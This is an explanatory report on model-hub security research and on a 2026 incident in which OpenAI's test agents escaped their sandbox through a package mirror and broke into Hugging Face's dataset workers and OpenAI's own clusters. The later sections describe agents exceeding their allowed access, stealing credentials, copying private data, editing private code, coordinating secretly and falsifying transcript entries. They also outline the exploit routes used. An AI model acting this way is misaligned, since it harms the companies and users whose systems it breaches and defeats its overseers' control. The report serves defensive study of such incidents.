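Hugging Face's scanning partners publish much larger numbers than these case reports do. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that the company's scanner had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. The scanner had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about seven per affected model.

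Protect AI flags any model that can run code of its author's choosing, whatever the author intended, so those figures are not a count of malware. It argues that attackers can hide harmful code in something that looks innocent, so a scanner that flags only code it classifies as harmful will sometimes miss an attack. In May 2026 The Next Web published *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), but the article's summary put the number of malicious entries on Hugging Face and a second site in the hundreds.

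In March 2025, when JFrog added its own scanner to the Hugging Face hub, it reviewed every model that Hugging Face's pickle scan had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of the warnings to be false (JFrog, 2025). Many came from getattr, a common Python function that attackers can misuse but that ordinary machine-learning software uses all the time. One of the flagged files was a harmless test, with a name indicating that any detection would be a mistake.

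JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in making the existing ones look bad, but the earlier academic search supports its main point. Zhao and colleagues list 3,853 appearances of risky functions in pickle files. Of these, 3,775 (98%) were getattr, and the researchers found no malicious use among those.

The two companies are partly answering different questions. A warning on a harmless model that can run code is correct if it means only that the file could be dangerous, not that someone is attacking the user. Most people who see a warning badge probably want to know whether they are under attack, and a rough calculation shows that the badge is a poor indicator of that.

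Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among 705,991. At the same rate, the 1.41 million repositories that Protect AI scanned would contain about 182:

1,410,000 × 91 ÷ 705,991 ≈ 182

Suppose the scanner was perfect at catching these and flagged all 182. It flagged 51,700 models altogether, so the chance that a flagged model is malicious would be

182 ÷ 51,700 ≈ 0.35%, or about 1 in 284.

The other 51,518 warnings would be about models that nobody built to do harm. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged model, finding the 182 would take about 8,600 hours, more than four years of full-time work.

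Before the scan, a model picked at random had about a 1 in 7,800 chance of being malicious. A warning makes the model about 27 times as likely to be malicious, but the probability is still small because malicious models are so rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

The calculation combines figures from two years and treats each flagged model as one repository, so the exact result is not very reliable. But the conclusion holds even if the error is large. If the 2024 search had missed nine out of every ten malicious models, the true number would be about 1,820, and a flagged model would still have only a 1 in 28 chance (about 3.5%) of being malicious. That happens to be close to the share of pickle warnings that JFrog did not dismiss.

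In March 2025, more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face carried the label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog argues that so many false alarms lead users to ignore the label, which makes a real attack more likely to go unnoticed.

The absence of a warning does not show that a model is safe, either. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. By the same reasoning as before, most of those 1,347 were probably harmless. But the most popular of the fake Qwen2 models in autumn 2026 was harmful, and it reached 28,412 downloads without a warning from any of the hub's scanners.

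## Had an upload reached a hub's own servers before 2026?

By spring 2024, security researchers had shown that an uploaded model could run code on the servers of the company that hosted it. They did this in a service that converted models on Hugging Face, in another that ran models for the site's visitors, and at Replicate, which runs customers' AI models on its own machines. None of the researchers or companies reported finding an earlier attacker.

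### The converter that had to open unsafe files

Converting a pickle file to safetensors requires loading it once, and Hugging Face ran a web page that did this. A visitor entered the name of a repository that contained a PyTorch model. The service loaded the model and wrote a safetensors copy, and an official bot then sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The visitor didn't have to own the repository, so anyone could propose moving a neglected public model to the safer format.

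HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, describes how the company's researchers attacked this service with a hostile model. The converter loaded pickle files without restricting the functions they could call. Its developers knew of the danger, because the program displayed a safety warning when run locally from the command line, but the web version skipped the warning. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of the safetensors software for the AI research group EleutherAI, had already listed the conversion program as open to arbitrary code execution.

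The researchers began with a harmless test on their own copy of the converter. They had to get past a check that stopped the conversion if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. But the converter ran this check after loading the pickle file, and by then hostile code could already have changed the converter itself. The researchers then submitted a model to the live service, which converted it and opened a pull request. They also got the service to contact an outside server they controlled.

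Running code there was a minor breach in itself, because the converter was a Space and any user can run code in a Space. This Space was valuable because it held the bot's credential, which the converter needed to open pull requests. HiddenLayer could see from the converter's published code that a hostile model could reach the credential, and the outside connection could have been used to send it out. The researchers wrote that they did not take the credential and stopped once they had confirmed their findings.

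An attacker with that credential could have proposed changes to any repository on the site under the bot's name. Owners would have had to accept the changes, but they had little reason to refuse a security improvement from an official bot. Nor could they have compared two files of weights by eye. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some. The owners of one Google image model, which had 3.8 million downloads in the month before the study, had accepted the bot's pull request but turned down another user's edit to the description. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

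HiddenLayer also argued that an attacker could have altered the converter so that it tampered with every model it handled afterwards. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers tested the idea on a Space they had built to resemble the converter. Their change survived a page reload, which shows that a Space can keep running an altered program from one visit to the next, but the real converter might have restarted more often.

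HiddenLayer's two accounts differ on how bad the flaw was. According to the study, most of the risk fell on repositories and their users, not on Hugging Face. It asks whether the service had already been compromised but offers no evidence that it had. *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, a press release, goes further and warns that anyone who had entered a credential to convert a private repository was "liable to have had their token stolen". HiddenLayer sells protection for AI models, which gives it a reason to prefer the stronger version. The tests provide good support for the study's narrower claim that a hostile model could have impersonated a bot that repository owners trusted.

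HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing, to give it time to shut the service down or add safeguards. Neither the study nor the security article Hugging Face published that April describes a fix to the converter.

### A hostile model on Hugging Face's inference servers

The cloud security company Wiz got further into Hugging Face's own systems, in research it published on 4 April 2024. It first examined hosted inference, which let visitors try a model on its web page, to find out what separated one customer's model from another's on the servers.

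The researchers altered a copy of GPT-2 to open a reverse shell when it loaded. They uploaded it as a private model and asked the service to run it, which gave them control of the container. Hugging Face scanned for dangerous pickle files at the time, but its inference service ran even flagged files, because many users still depended on the format.

The model ran in a pod, a small group of containers managed by Kubernetes, which many companies use to run clusters of machines. The cluster was on Amazon's cloud, where a machine can get details about itself, including credentials, from an internal "metadata service". These credentials were for the node (the machine running the pods), not for customers' models, but pods could fetch them too. With the node's credentials, the researchers could list the pods in the cluster and read secrets stored there.

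Wiz described this as a common insecure default in Amazon's Kubernetes service and had built a public training exercise around it before looking at Hugging Face. It recommended a setting that keeps pods from reaching the metadata service.

In its introduction, Wiz says that the researchers compromised the whole inference service and could have reached other customers' models. In the detailed account, they report obtaining secrets that they judged would have let an attacker move through the cluster, but they do not report opening any other customer's model. Their inference that they could have done so was well founded, but they did not demonstrate it.

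The researchers also tested Spaces. They found that a running application was well isolated, so they tried to run code earlier, while Hugging Face was building the container image from the uploader's instructions. The build machine could connect to an internal registry that stored container images for other customers too. Wiz found that it could read and overwrite every image there. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application, though Wiz doesn't report changing any.

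Hugging Face had given less protection to the environment where its servers prepare an uploaded application than to the one where the application runs. An operator can easily make this mistake, because a build looks like the company's own routine work even when a stranger wrote the instructions. Dataset conversion is the same kind of preparation.

Hugging Face said in an article published alongside Wiz's that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. Wiz called the risks "critical", while Hugging Face wrote of "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments", but the two companies did not dispute the facts. Hugging Face had also started using Wiz's products to monitor its systems, so neither company was a disinterested judge of the repairs.

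The two flaws Wiz found at Hugging Face were in the servers that built and ran uploads, so removing one hostile model would not have stopped another from exploiting them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* wrongly described them as flaws in the uploaded models.

In its article, Hugging Face considered whether to ban pickle, do nothing or find a middle ground. It chose the middle ground "for now", with warnings, scanners, support for safetensors and stronger separation around the areas where models run. It argued that many people use pickle only for tests or other low-risk work. Accepting pickle means the company has to contain every hostile file it loads, which it described as a burden on its engineering and security teams. It also warned that it might drop pickle in the near future, but it still accepted the format in 2026.

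### Replicate's shared queue

Replicate's business was running models that customers uploaded as container images. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers uploaded a malicious container. They didn't need a flaw in a file format to run code, so the test was whether Replicate could isolate that code from other customers' code.

Each model ran next to a trusted helper program that Replicate called the director. The director collected customers' requests, passed them to the model and sent back the results. To do this, it held credentials that the model was not supposed to have.

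Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* explains what went wrong. Replicate had separated the model and the director into different processes but had missed that they shared a network. The model's container also had permission to inspect and create raw network traffic, and the director's internal traffic was unencrypted, so a hostile model could eavesdrop on the director. Replicate already knew it should encrypt this traffic but thought the network isolation around the containers gave it more time.

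Wiz used the shared network to send commands over a connection that the director's side had already opened to a queue of requests from many customers. To show that one account could interfere with another, the researchers set up a second account and changed one of its queued requests. A server they controlled then received the request's input and the model's output, and they showed that they could also alter the output.

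This was stronger evidence of access between accounts than Wiz had published about Hugging Face, and the researchers got it without targeting a real customer. Wiz wrote that the work compromised no customer data. But the test ran on the live queue, and the researchers had to examine real traffic to work out that customers shared it. An attacker could have used the same access to read other people's prompts, query their private models and change the answers they received.

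Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate first started encrypting its internal traffic, which was a large job. Wiz then suggested removing the containers' raw network permissions, and Replicate did so on 2 February, within 24 hours of that conversation and a little over two weeks after the first report. By 20 February it was also encrypting all internal traffic from the pods that ran models. Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had known of the flaw or used it. Wiz's findings became public in May, when The Hacker News' *Replicate AI Service* (2024) called the flaw critical. Replicate also acknowledged that a hostile model could have reached sensitive data.

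Wiz later got into the same queue another way. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to graphics processors. A specially prepared container image could use the flaw to reach the files of the machine running it. At Replicate, the researchers used those files to find the queue's password. Encrypting the traffic had prevented eavesdropping, but it did not protect the password from someone who could read the machine's files.

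The researchers also exploited the flaw at DigitalOcean, another cloud company, and found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes. These could have exposed customers' secrets, source code and models. Nvidia has since fixed the toolkit, and Wiz worked with all three companies on the repairs. Ben-Sasson and Riancho concluded that a container should not be the only barrier between a stranger's code and the machine that runs it.

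### Was the lesson applied to datasets?

At both Hugging Face and Replicate, a program that opened strangers' files could reach something that gave power over other people's work: a bot's credential in the converter, a node's identity in the inference service, and the queue at Replicate. Hostile code was foreseeable in all three cases, and running customers' code was Replicate's whole product. The harm hostile code could do depended on what the operator had left within its reach. HiddenLayer made this point about the converter in 2024, arguing that even a sandboxed application should not run arbitrary code while it performs an important service for the community.

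The public advice that followed was mostly about models. In CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, urged "providers who run users' AI models in a shared environment" to check for similar weaknesses and isolate their customers. Hugging Face also wrote about protecting the areas where models run. Wiz had studied hosted inference and Spaces but did not describe the dataset viewer. Its workers prepare tables for a web page, so they may not have seemed like a place where strangers could run programs.

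According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers in July 2026. They also obtained node credentials from Amazon's metadata service, as Wiz had done two years earlier. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face introduced a cluster-wide block on pods reaching that service only after the break-in. Forkast also lists the block among the repairs.

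The dataset cluster therefore lacked a protection that Wiz had recommended to Hugging Face 27 months earlier. This is consistent with the company's 2024 statement that it had resolved the issues Wiz found, because those issues were in other services. But it suggests that Hugging Face had not extended the fix to every system that opened strangers' files. The connection is an inference from the separate accounts, since noze does not mention Wiz's research.

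Blocking the pods' access to the metadata service would have closed one of the agents' routes, but they had others, so it might not have changed the outcome. According to noze, a single stolen credential also gave the agents administrator rights over several clusters because of an old configuration error.

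## How did AI agents break into Hugging Face through uploaded datasets?

On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents uploaded datasets to Hugging Face that made a dataset worker expose its credentials and, later that day, run the agents' commands. By Monday the agents had run code on 41 workers, gained administrator-level access inside the company's clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

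OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access but reached the internet through OpenAI's internal package store. They then inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions related to their tasks.

According to OpenAI, two models took part. An internal research model, which the company had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, carried out most of the attack. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that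 roughly 700 agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. Its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July, and OpenAI published its technical report in August.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face could reconstruct, on a machine outside its network |
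| Friday 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user credentials |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:35 | An agent uploads the first hostile data file |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A worker opens the file and returns its own secrets |
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | A worker runs an agent's command for the first time |
| Around midnight that night | The agents gain administrator-level access to a cluster |
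| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | The agents download private source code |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its agents were involved |

### Leaked credentials and a borrowed machine

The 14 credentials were in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The agent that found them confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. It then posted the credentials on a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's package store, so other agents could also publish datasets under strangers' names.

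These credentials were little more useful for publishing a dataset than a new account, which anyone can open, and they didn't give the agents control of Hugging Face's servers. The break-in depended on how Hugging Face's software processed an ordinary user's upload.

The agents also needed somewhere to work from, so they took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public without a password. The program was part of a setup for CyberGym, another security benchmark. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform, but they could now run any code inside that customer's container and send requests from it.

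ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning projects, notes in its summary of the timeline that this machine had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal clusters. The agents had to get in through something Hugging Face accepted from the public, and the dataset viewer opened uploaded datasets automatically.

### A data file that pointed to the worker's secrets

The first flaw involved a data file that pointed to another file for its contents. Some scientific formats allow this so that a small file can describe a table while a larger one holds the numbers.

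The reference in the agents' dataset pointed to information stored on the worker itself. The worker read this information and returned it as if it were the first rows of a table. The information included credentials for Hugging Face's production environment, the systems that serve its users.

The disclosure came only three minutes after the upload, and the credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. Agents working on other test tasks then repeated the first agent's trick.

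The agents could read secrets this way, but they couldn't yet run their own code on the worker.

OpenAI also describes a separate memory error that an agent exploited on Saturday afternoon. Another specially made data file caused a worker to read too far and return a small piece of neighboring memory. The service's file-reading software therefore had at least one weakness besides the two flaws that let the agents in, which are the only ones that accounts of the break-in usually count.

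### A setting that ran as code

The second flaw was a template injection in a dataset's configuration. A configuration can use a placeholder to avoid repetition, for instance when a dataset has a thousand files with numbered names.

Hugging Face's worker used a full template language to evaluate a value from the uploader's configuration, and didn't restrict what the template could do. The agents put an instruction where the software expected a harmless value, and the worker carried it out.

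One agent confirmed that this was possible but did not run a command. Soon afterwards, at 16:07 on Saturday, an agent used the same method to run one. OpenAI considers this the first time one of its agents ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. It happened about eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure of secrets.

Hugging Face might have been able to stop the agents during those hours, when the agents could read some secrets but did not control a worker. But revoking the first stolen credentials would probably not have been enough, because the second attack exploited a different flaw and again began with a dataset that any user could have published.

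### The first disclosure described a different flaw

On 16 July, Hugging Face said that the malicious dataset had used both the template injection and "a remote-code dataset loader" to run code. The second term suggests that the dataset came with its own program and that the worker ran it.

The later timeline described that flaw differently. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, summarizes the timeline as two attacks on the same loader, which took its instructions from a configuration. The first attack disclosed files and the second ran code. According to OpenAI's report, too, the first attack ran no commands.

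The later version is more convincing. Hugging Face wrote the first notice within days of the break-in, while it was still working out what had happened. By 27 July it had reconstructed the events almost minute by minute. OpenAI used its agents' own records and gave the same description.

In the later version, both routes relied on faults in how Hugging Face's own software read data files and settings, so refusing to run programs that come with datasets would have closed neither. That refusal would have closed one route if the first version had been right.

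### How far the agents got

The agents spread from the first worker to 40 more and gained full control of at least one node. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, internal chat, private network and source code. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access in the company's clusters. Over the rest of the weekend they copied private data, and early on Monday they downloaded the four code repositories.

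"Administrator-level" can mean several kinds of access, and OpenAI's report is inconsistent about how much the agents had. Its summary says they had access equivalent to an administrator's in one cluster and started a highly privileged program in another. A more detailed passage describes the access to the first cluster as "read-only", meaning that the agents could see what was there but not necessarily change it. The report later refers to administrative access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters", which matches HiddenLayer's summary of Hugging Face's timeline. At a minimum, the agents could list everything in one cluster and start their own programs in another.

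Some of Hugging Face's internal limits did work. A GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for that worker's node. These let it look up the node and its own pod, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The agents that got further used other credentials with broader permissions.

OpenAI's report shows that the agents copied private data as well as reading it. One agent uploaded an encrypted copy of a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive to a public dataset. Another downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. A GPT-5.6 agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. All of this data may have come from the five customer datasets that Hugging Face found the agents had read, so the two companies' accounts don't necessarily conflict. But private data left its owners' control, and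 OpenAI's report doesn't establish whether anyone else downloaded the public copies.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked the container images and software packages it publishes and found them clean. This was probably the most important finding for people who download files from the hub.

However, Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an attacker may have had permission to change a company's software even if no altered package ever reached the public. OpenAI's report describes such a case. On 13 July the agents changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and opened a draft proposal to add the change to the main version. This set off an automatic test that ran the agents' code. The change was never merged or released, so it did not reach the public software.

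Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do. OpenAI's account partly supports this. For example, one agent tested the template flaw without running a command. But other agents republished private data and edited private code.

### More than 17,000 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Its animated replay of the timeline, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613, which matches the sum of the daily counts noze took from the timeline.

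| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total | What the agents were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Taking over the outside machine |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Finding user credentials |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Exploiting both flaws and spreading between workers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Gaining wider access and copying private data |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Downloading source code, until Hugging Face cut them off |

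More than a quarter of the actions (4,914) took place on Thursday and Friday, before any Hugging Face worker had opened a malicious file. Many of the actions were preparation on someone else's machine, although news reports often present the total as the number of actions against Hugging Face.

On Saturday the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds, day and night. A human team would struggle to keep up that pace, but hundreds of agents could do it easily because each needed to act only occasionally.

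The real total was probably higher, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover. Its first disclosure mentioned "tens of thousands of automated actions" but only about 17,000 recorded events. Much of the log also came from the outside machine, and the agents had ways of reaching Hugging Face without going through it.

The count is a poor measure of how many actions achieved anything. Hugging Face's investigators had to separate real damage from decoy activity, so at least some actions served only to distract. OpenAI's table of key events has 34 entries for these five days, or about one for every 520 recovered actions. This ratio is not a success rate, because OpenAI chose which events to include, several concern its own systems, and a single event could have taken hundreds of actions.

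The agents' messages are a partial check on the timing. Wijk and colleagues analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and found that activity there also peaked on Saturday. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files were about the attack on Hugging Face.

Early on Sunday, many of the agents stopped at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not explain this, but they found that two groups that had started at different times both stopped then. The drop in activity on Sunday may therefore have resulted more from how OpenAI ran its test than from anything Hugging Face did.

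### Detection over a weekend

Hugging Face first detected the attack through its monitoring system, which collects records of activity on the company's servers and uses a language model to separate worrying signals from the many harmless ones. Several of the worrying signals together pointed to a break-in.

The agents got their first secrets before dawn on Saturday. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion the following Thursday and said it had detected and responded to it "earlier this week". Its listed repairs included a change to make serious alerts reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This strongly suggests that at least one important alert went unseen for too long over the weekend.

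Any delay must have been shorter than 58 hours, and it could have been much shorter. An alert about the dataset workers could hardly have come before the first disclosure of secrets at 04:38 on Saturday, and the security team had already cut the agents' network access by the time of the last recorded action, at 14:14 on Monday.

Even a delay of a few hours would have mattered, because the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator-level access. A warning left unanswered from Saturday evening until Sunday morning would have given them most of that time.

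Removing the agents was also difficult. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, they spent about two and a half days inside and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. They had stolen many credentials and had footholds on many machines, so losing one credential or machine did not stop them. Hugging Face closed both routes in the dataset service, rebuilt the compromised nodes and revoked the affected credentials. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised all users to replace their access tokens.

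### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face knew early on that it was dealing with AI agents. In its first disclosure, the company described many short-lived sandboxes carrying out thousands of small steps, and suggested that the attacker had built on a security research tool. The agents did turn out to come from a security test. But the company didn't yet know which model they used, and thought it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one.

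On 17 July, OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems led its staff to the ExploitGym test. At first they had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account the agents had used to keep stolen data on an outside storage service.

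OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

Any one of these matches could have had another explanation. For example, several attackers can use the same leaked credential. Together, the matches left little doubt about the connection, and the agents' records later confirmed it, since Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' plans for attacking Hugging Face.

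Neither company learned who was responsible until a week after the break-in ended. OpenAI had the agents' records all along, but it connected them to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in publicly and a separate alert had prompted a search. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection if the agents had not gone on to attack its own systems.

### How reliable the accounts are

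Hugging Face has the best evidence of what happened on its own servers. Its staff recovered a log from the outside machine and matched the actions in it with records from the dataset workers. According to the part of the timeline Schneier quotes, the agents had encrypted many of their instructions, and Hugging Face decoded most of them using an open-weight model.

Another weakness of the outside log is that the agents had full control of the machine it came from, so they could have deleted or changed entries. They did tamper with other records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries that disguised which command an agent was running in about 7% of the test transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. There's no sign that the agents tampered with the log Hugging Face recovered. The company could check any action that reached its servers against its own records, but it had no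 such check on what the agents did elsewhere.

OpenAI has information that Hugging Face did not have, including which model each agent used and what the agent was reasoning about when it acted. It knows less directly about the effects inside Hugging Face, from its agents' records and from working with that company. OpenAI also has a stake in how people understand the event. By mid-September, the attorneys general of 15 US states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence about it, according to 凤凰网's *再添新线索* (2026). OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

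Wijk and colleagues had more independence but a narrower task. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read in that time, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, though they call these agents "often-unreliable". Their work supports the claim that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. Their task didn't include checking OpenAI's own report, so their work doesn't independently confirm the number of workers or the extent of the cluster access.

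The accounts also differ on when the attack began. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts at 02:28 on 9 July, while OpenAI says its agents first ran code on the outside machine at 08:30. Both could be right, because Hugging Face's log includes submissions to the CyberGym program as well as commands, so the earliest entries may be failed attempts or ordinary use of a public service.

The agents' motive is partly a matter of interpretation. Hugging Face and OpenAI say the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

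### Earlier activity in May

OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts before the July break-in. According to OpenAI, on 13 May an agent in a training run used a publicly exposed credential to look for a protein database file it needed for its task. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed credentials and used Hugging Face to set up a relay for reaching other websites. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July break-in.

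In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller reported that the events of 13 May had gone further. *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CNA, reported that agents had hijacked accounts and tested the site for vulnerabilities. 凤凰网 reported that Wiedermann-Moeller had found they used two accounts to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. This looked like an attempt to find a way in, but there was no evidence that it had worked. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that it was part of the July attack.

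OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the events of 13 May and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. The report does include that date, but it describes an agent searching for a file and does not mention that agents sent malformed files to the servers. Readers would not have known from the report that agents were testing how Hugging Face handled strange uploads two months before other agents got in that way.

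Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the much larger July attack if it had noticed this behavior in May. That is hard to prove, because the July agents were working on a different task and found the two flaws themselves. But OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and most of those signals came from its own package store.

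## What did the same agents do to OpenAI's own research tooling, and why?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs and tests used the company's package mirror to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They gained administrator access to the mirror three times and, on 19 July, to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some OpenAI staff had noticed parts of this activity in late May.

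### What the mirror did for OpenAI

When a program in a sandbox requests a software package from the package mirror, the mirror downloads it from a public registry, reads its description to find which other packages it depends on, and stores a copy. The next machine to request that package gets the stored copy. OpenAI's mirror handled container images the same way. It ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, which also scans models on Hugging Face.

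The mirror needed the internet access that OpenAI's sandboxes lacked, so an agent that could misuse the mirror could get out.

Like hubs, mirrors ingest files automatically. A hub opens a stranger's file when the stranger uploads it, while a mirror opens one when a machine inside the lab requests it. Other machines then trust the copy because it comes from the lab's own server. An agent that can both send requests to the mirror and publish files outside the lab can therefore choose what the mirror opens.

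OpenAI had also given many sandboxes the same credential for the mirror, so agents that were supposed to work alone shared an account. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from another. An agent could see which packages other agents were fetching and work out that it was not alone.

### From a note to control of a cluster

| Date in 2026 | What the agents achieved | What OpenAI noticed |
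|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the mirror | No known alert |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Became administrators of the mirror | An alert the next day; staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in on 5 July |
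| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new board | No known alert |
| 9 July | Began an attack that replaced a trusted image in the mirror's cache | No known alert |
| 13 July | Became administrators of the mirror again | No known alert |
| 19 July | Became administrators of the mirror a third time, and of a research cluster | An alert at 12:03 UTC; began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

It began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get out through the mirror and failed, but it left a file there in the process. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, left a note in the mirror asking others to "upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes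 and began to reply. They did not have to exploit any flaw to do this, because the shared credential already let them write files. (OpenAI's list of key events dates the first file an agent wrote there to 20 April, so the habit may be older than this.)

By 26 May, agents had found a way to make the mirror contact outside websites for them. On 11 June, according to Willison's account of OpenAI's Black Hat talk, the company started training the persistent research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. That model could also use the mirror, which still held the messages from earlier models.

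On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test exploited a flaw in how the mirror renewed credentials and became its administrators. They created accounts for themselves and within three days were running their own programs on the mirror. The traffic overwhelmed the mirror, and it went down late on 4 July.

OpenAI took the mirror offline, replaced it with a fresh copy, stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential, blocked the flawed function and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror had come online, an agent reached an outside website. Later that day the agents had a new message board, made of folder names instead of files.

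The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the research model kept what it had learned in training while the first board and the internet route existed. Still, Wijk and colleagues describe the agent that started the main July board creating test folders to find out what the mirror allowed, rather than simply repeating an earlier method. The agent took about seven hours to realize that a folder's name could carry a request for help.

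After that, misuse far exceeded the mirror's ordinary use. By 20 July, the part of the cache that served as the main board held about 20 million files and folders. Wijk and colleagues sampled the entries that were not messages and judged that fewer than 5% looked like normal package requests.

On 19 July, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to get from the mirror's container to the machine running it. They then gained administrator access to the cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. They read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service, and may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says no customer data or products were affected. During the cleanup, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages.

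### A package that ran code while the mirror read it

On the morning of 13 July, the agents had the mirror fetch a package they had prepared for the programming language Ruby. When the mirror handled a request about the package, it rebuilt objects from the package's contents before checking that they were safe, which ran the agents' code. Pickle has the same kind of weakness, because loading a pickle file can run code before a later check can stop it.

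The agents had the attack ready but held off using it for about five and a half hours because they were waiting for a signal from other agents on the board.

The attack gave the agents the mirror's signing key, a secret number that the mirror uses to mark credentials as genuine. Anyone with the key can make new administrator credentials, so revoking the stolen ones doesn't keep an attacker out until the owner also replaces the key. OpenAI did not yet know about the theft.

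The agents also left the stolen key material, along with code for using it, in a part of the mirror's cache that any sandbox could read. Six days later, agents running a different unreleased model found both and used them to become administrators too, without needing to find a flaw in the mirror.

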